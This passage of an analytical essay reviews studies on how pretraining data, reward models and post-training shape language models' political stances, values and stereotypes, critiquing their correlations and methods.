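|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 after instruction tuning | Instruction data | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Olmo 3 final version | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the model's many invalid answers. Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant, though less strongly. This suggests that post-training strengthened existing positions, at least in this model family.

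#### What a correlation of 0.88 can't show

The study doesn't establish that a developer could change a model's politics by choosing different pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues describe the correlation as associative, not causal.

The four datasets used before post-training have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. The correlation between The Pile and RefinedWeb is 0.997. Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, so its correlation with The Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. The Pile would therefore match Falcon2's political stances about as well as RefinedWeb does. Because the correlations barely depend on which dataset is paired with which model, they can't show that the choice between these datasets matters.

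Eight issues are also very few data points for a correlation. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairs in the average are stages of Olmo 3, so they are not independent.

The measure also does not capture the change most relevant here. If upweighting encyclopedias made a model half as opinionated on every issue, its correlation with the old training data would stay the same, because correlation ignores the overall size of the stances.

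Ceron and colleagues found that The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they call the least curated datasets, differ significantly from both Olmo 3 sets on foreign policy and free-market policy. They conclude that curation preserves the direction of a stance but can change its strength. I don't think the comparison shows much about curation. The Pile's developers picked its sources by hand and gave Wikipedia extra weight, so it is odd to call it one of the least curated datasets. Olmo 3's text is also newer, and political writing changes over time.

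### Differences that start in the base model

If pretraining does give a model certain values, these could also enter post-training through the reward model. Preference training often uses a reward model to score the answers of the model being trained, and developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The paper then looks at two groups of words from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

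Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, which means the models weren't simply giving familiar words higher scores.

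The evidence is weaker for other values. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but they did so for both the best and the worst thing. This looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral position.

The researchers found the same agency and communion pattern in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, before any instruction tuning. They also trained new reward models from the instruction-tuned versions on identical preference data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training and then stabilised, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Two reward models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method is designed to preserve abilities of the original model.

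This is good evidence that something in a base model persists through later training, but little evidence of what persists. Llama and Gemma differ in design and vocabulary as well as pretraining data, and neither Meta nor Google has published its full training mixture. The preference for "freedom" over "love" could come from the share of encyclopedias, the share of code or something unrelated to data. One-word answers are also very different from a considered opinion on a moral question.

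Comparing finished models is even less informative about the cause, because any stage of training could be responsible. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models from different developers relied on different moral foundations, which are basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models also differed from a nationally representative human sample, and the differences were larger in more capable models.

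### How example answers change a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances through post-training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o estimate whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They used base models in two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and tuned them on example answers from either WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers).

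The choice of training examples made a large difference. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the answers in each dataset, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

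WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. A model can therefore learn a neutral tone from being tuned on these answers, regardless of how much encyclopedia text was in its pretraining data. Llama and Qwen also shifted in the same direction when tuned on the same examples, which suggests that example answers can outweigh some differences between base models.

Bhatia and colleagues report that standard preference training then changed stances very little, but their table is less clear. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with one common method and by 0.27 with another, both more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that they treat as evidence of Alpaca's influence. Still, the changes on abortion were much smaller, and their explanation is plausible. In ordinary preference data, the better and worse answers usually differ in wording or length but take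 much the same position.

To test this, they generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with one preference method raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 0.53. The method had less effect when it rewarded the stance that instruction tuning had made unlikely, and another method had almost no effect in either direction. So preference training can change a model's stance, but only if the data contain a real disagreement and the method allows the stance to shift.

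These results are compatible with the reward-model study, which measures something different. A model can learn from example answers to give a balanced reply about immigration and still be more likely to call freedom the greatest thing ever. *Value Drifts* also doesn't vary pretraining, so it can't show how much of a stance would remain if two base models had learned from very different text.

### The nearest matched test measures stereotypes

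No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on raw and educational web text and then measured their moral or political stances. The closest, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 models with 1 billion parameters each from the public DataDecide collection. The models differ in pretraining data but share the same design and training settings.

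The study measured social stereotypes with the CrowS-Pairs test, in which a model assigns probabilities to two nearly identical sentences, such as one calling the people of a country lazy and one calling them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable, so 50 means no preference.

| Pretraining data | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57.2 |
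| C4 | 58.2 |
| Falcon's web data | 58.3 |
| DCLM | 59.2 |
| DCLM, top 3% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 52.0 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was only 1 point less stereotyped than the one trained on C4, a difference small enough to be chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a range of 3.9.

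The 7-point drop after strict educational filtering of DCLM is too large to dismiss in the same way. But it is one model out of 25, and singling out an extreme result makes it seem more unusual than it is. Using DCLM's own classifier to keep the top 10% of pages raised the score by 3.7 points for one dataset and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Scores on a second stereotype test rose in both cases.

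The study is more convincing on where stereotypes come from. A model's preference for a stereotyped sentence tended to be stronger when its words occurred together more often in the pretraining text. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, most of the preference appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages changed it only slightly. Penedo and colleagues had found that in FineWeb-Edu, "woman" is associated less with dating and more with pregnancy and health. The study's results make it more likely that such differences in the text carry over to the model.

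A stereotype score doesn't measure a model's moral stance, however. A model may assign high probability to a sentence about lazy foreigners because people often write such sentences, and still argue against prejudice when asked for its view. It could also assign the two sentences equal probability and still favour strict limits on immigration.

The DataDecide models could support the missing test, because they include one trained on FineWeb-Edu and others trained on less selective web text. However, it is difficult to get small base models to answer questions. Yahia and colleagues tried a question-answering test of bias on other base models and found that early versions often gave no valid answer, even after five examples. Tuning the models on example answers would fix this, but the examples would have to avoid politics and morals, because tuning on WildChat and Alpaca quickly changed models'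 stances. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities of paired statements for and against a policy, as the stereotype tests do. They would need to write each pair in both an encyclopedia style and a forum style, because a model trained on educational text might otherwise assign higher probability to whichever statement sounds more like a textbook.
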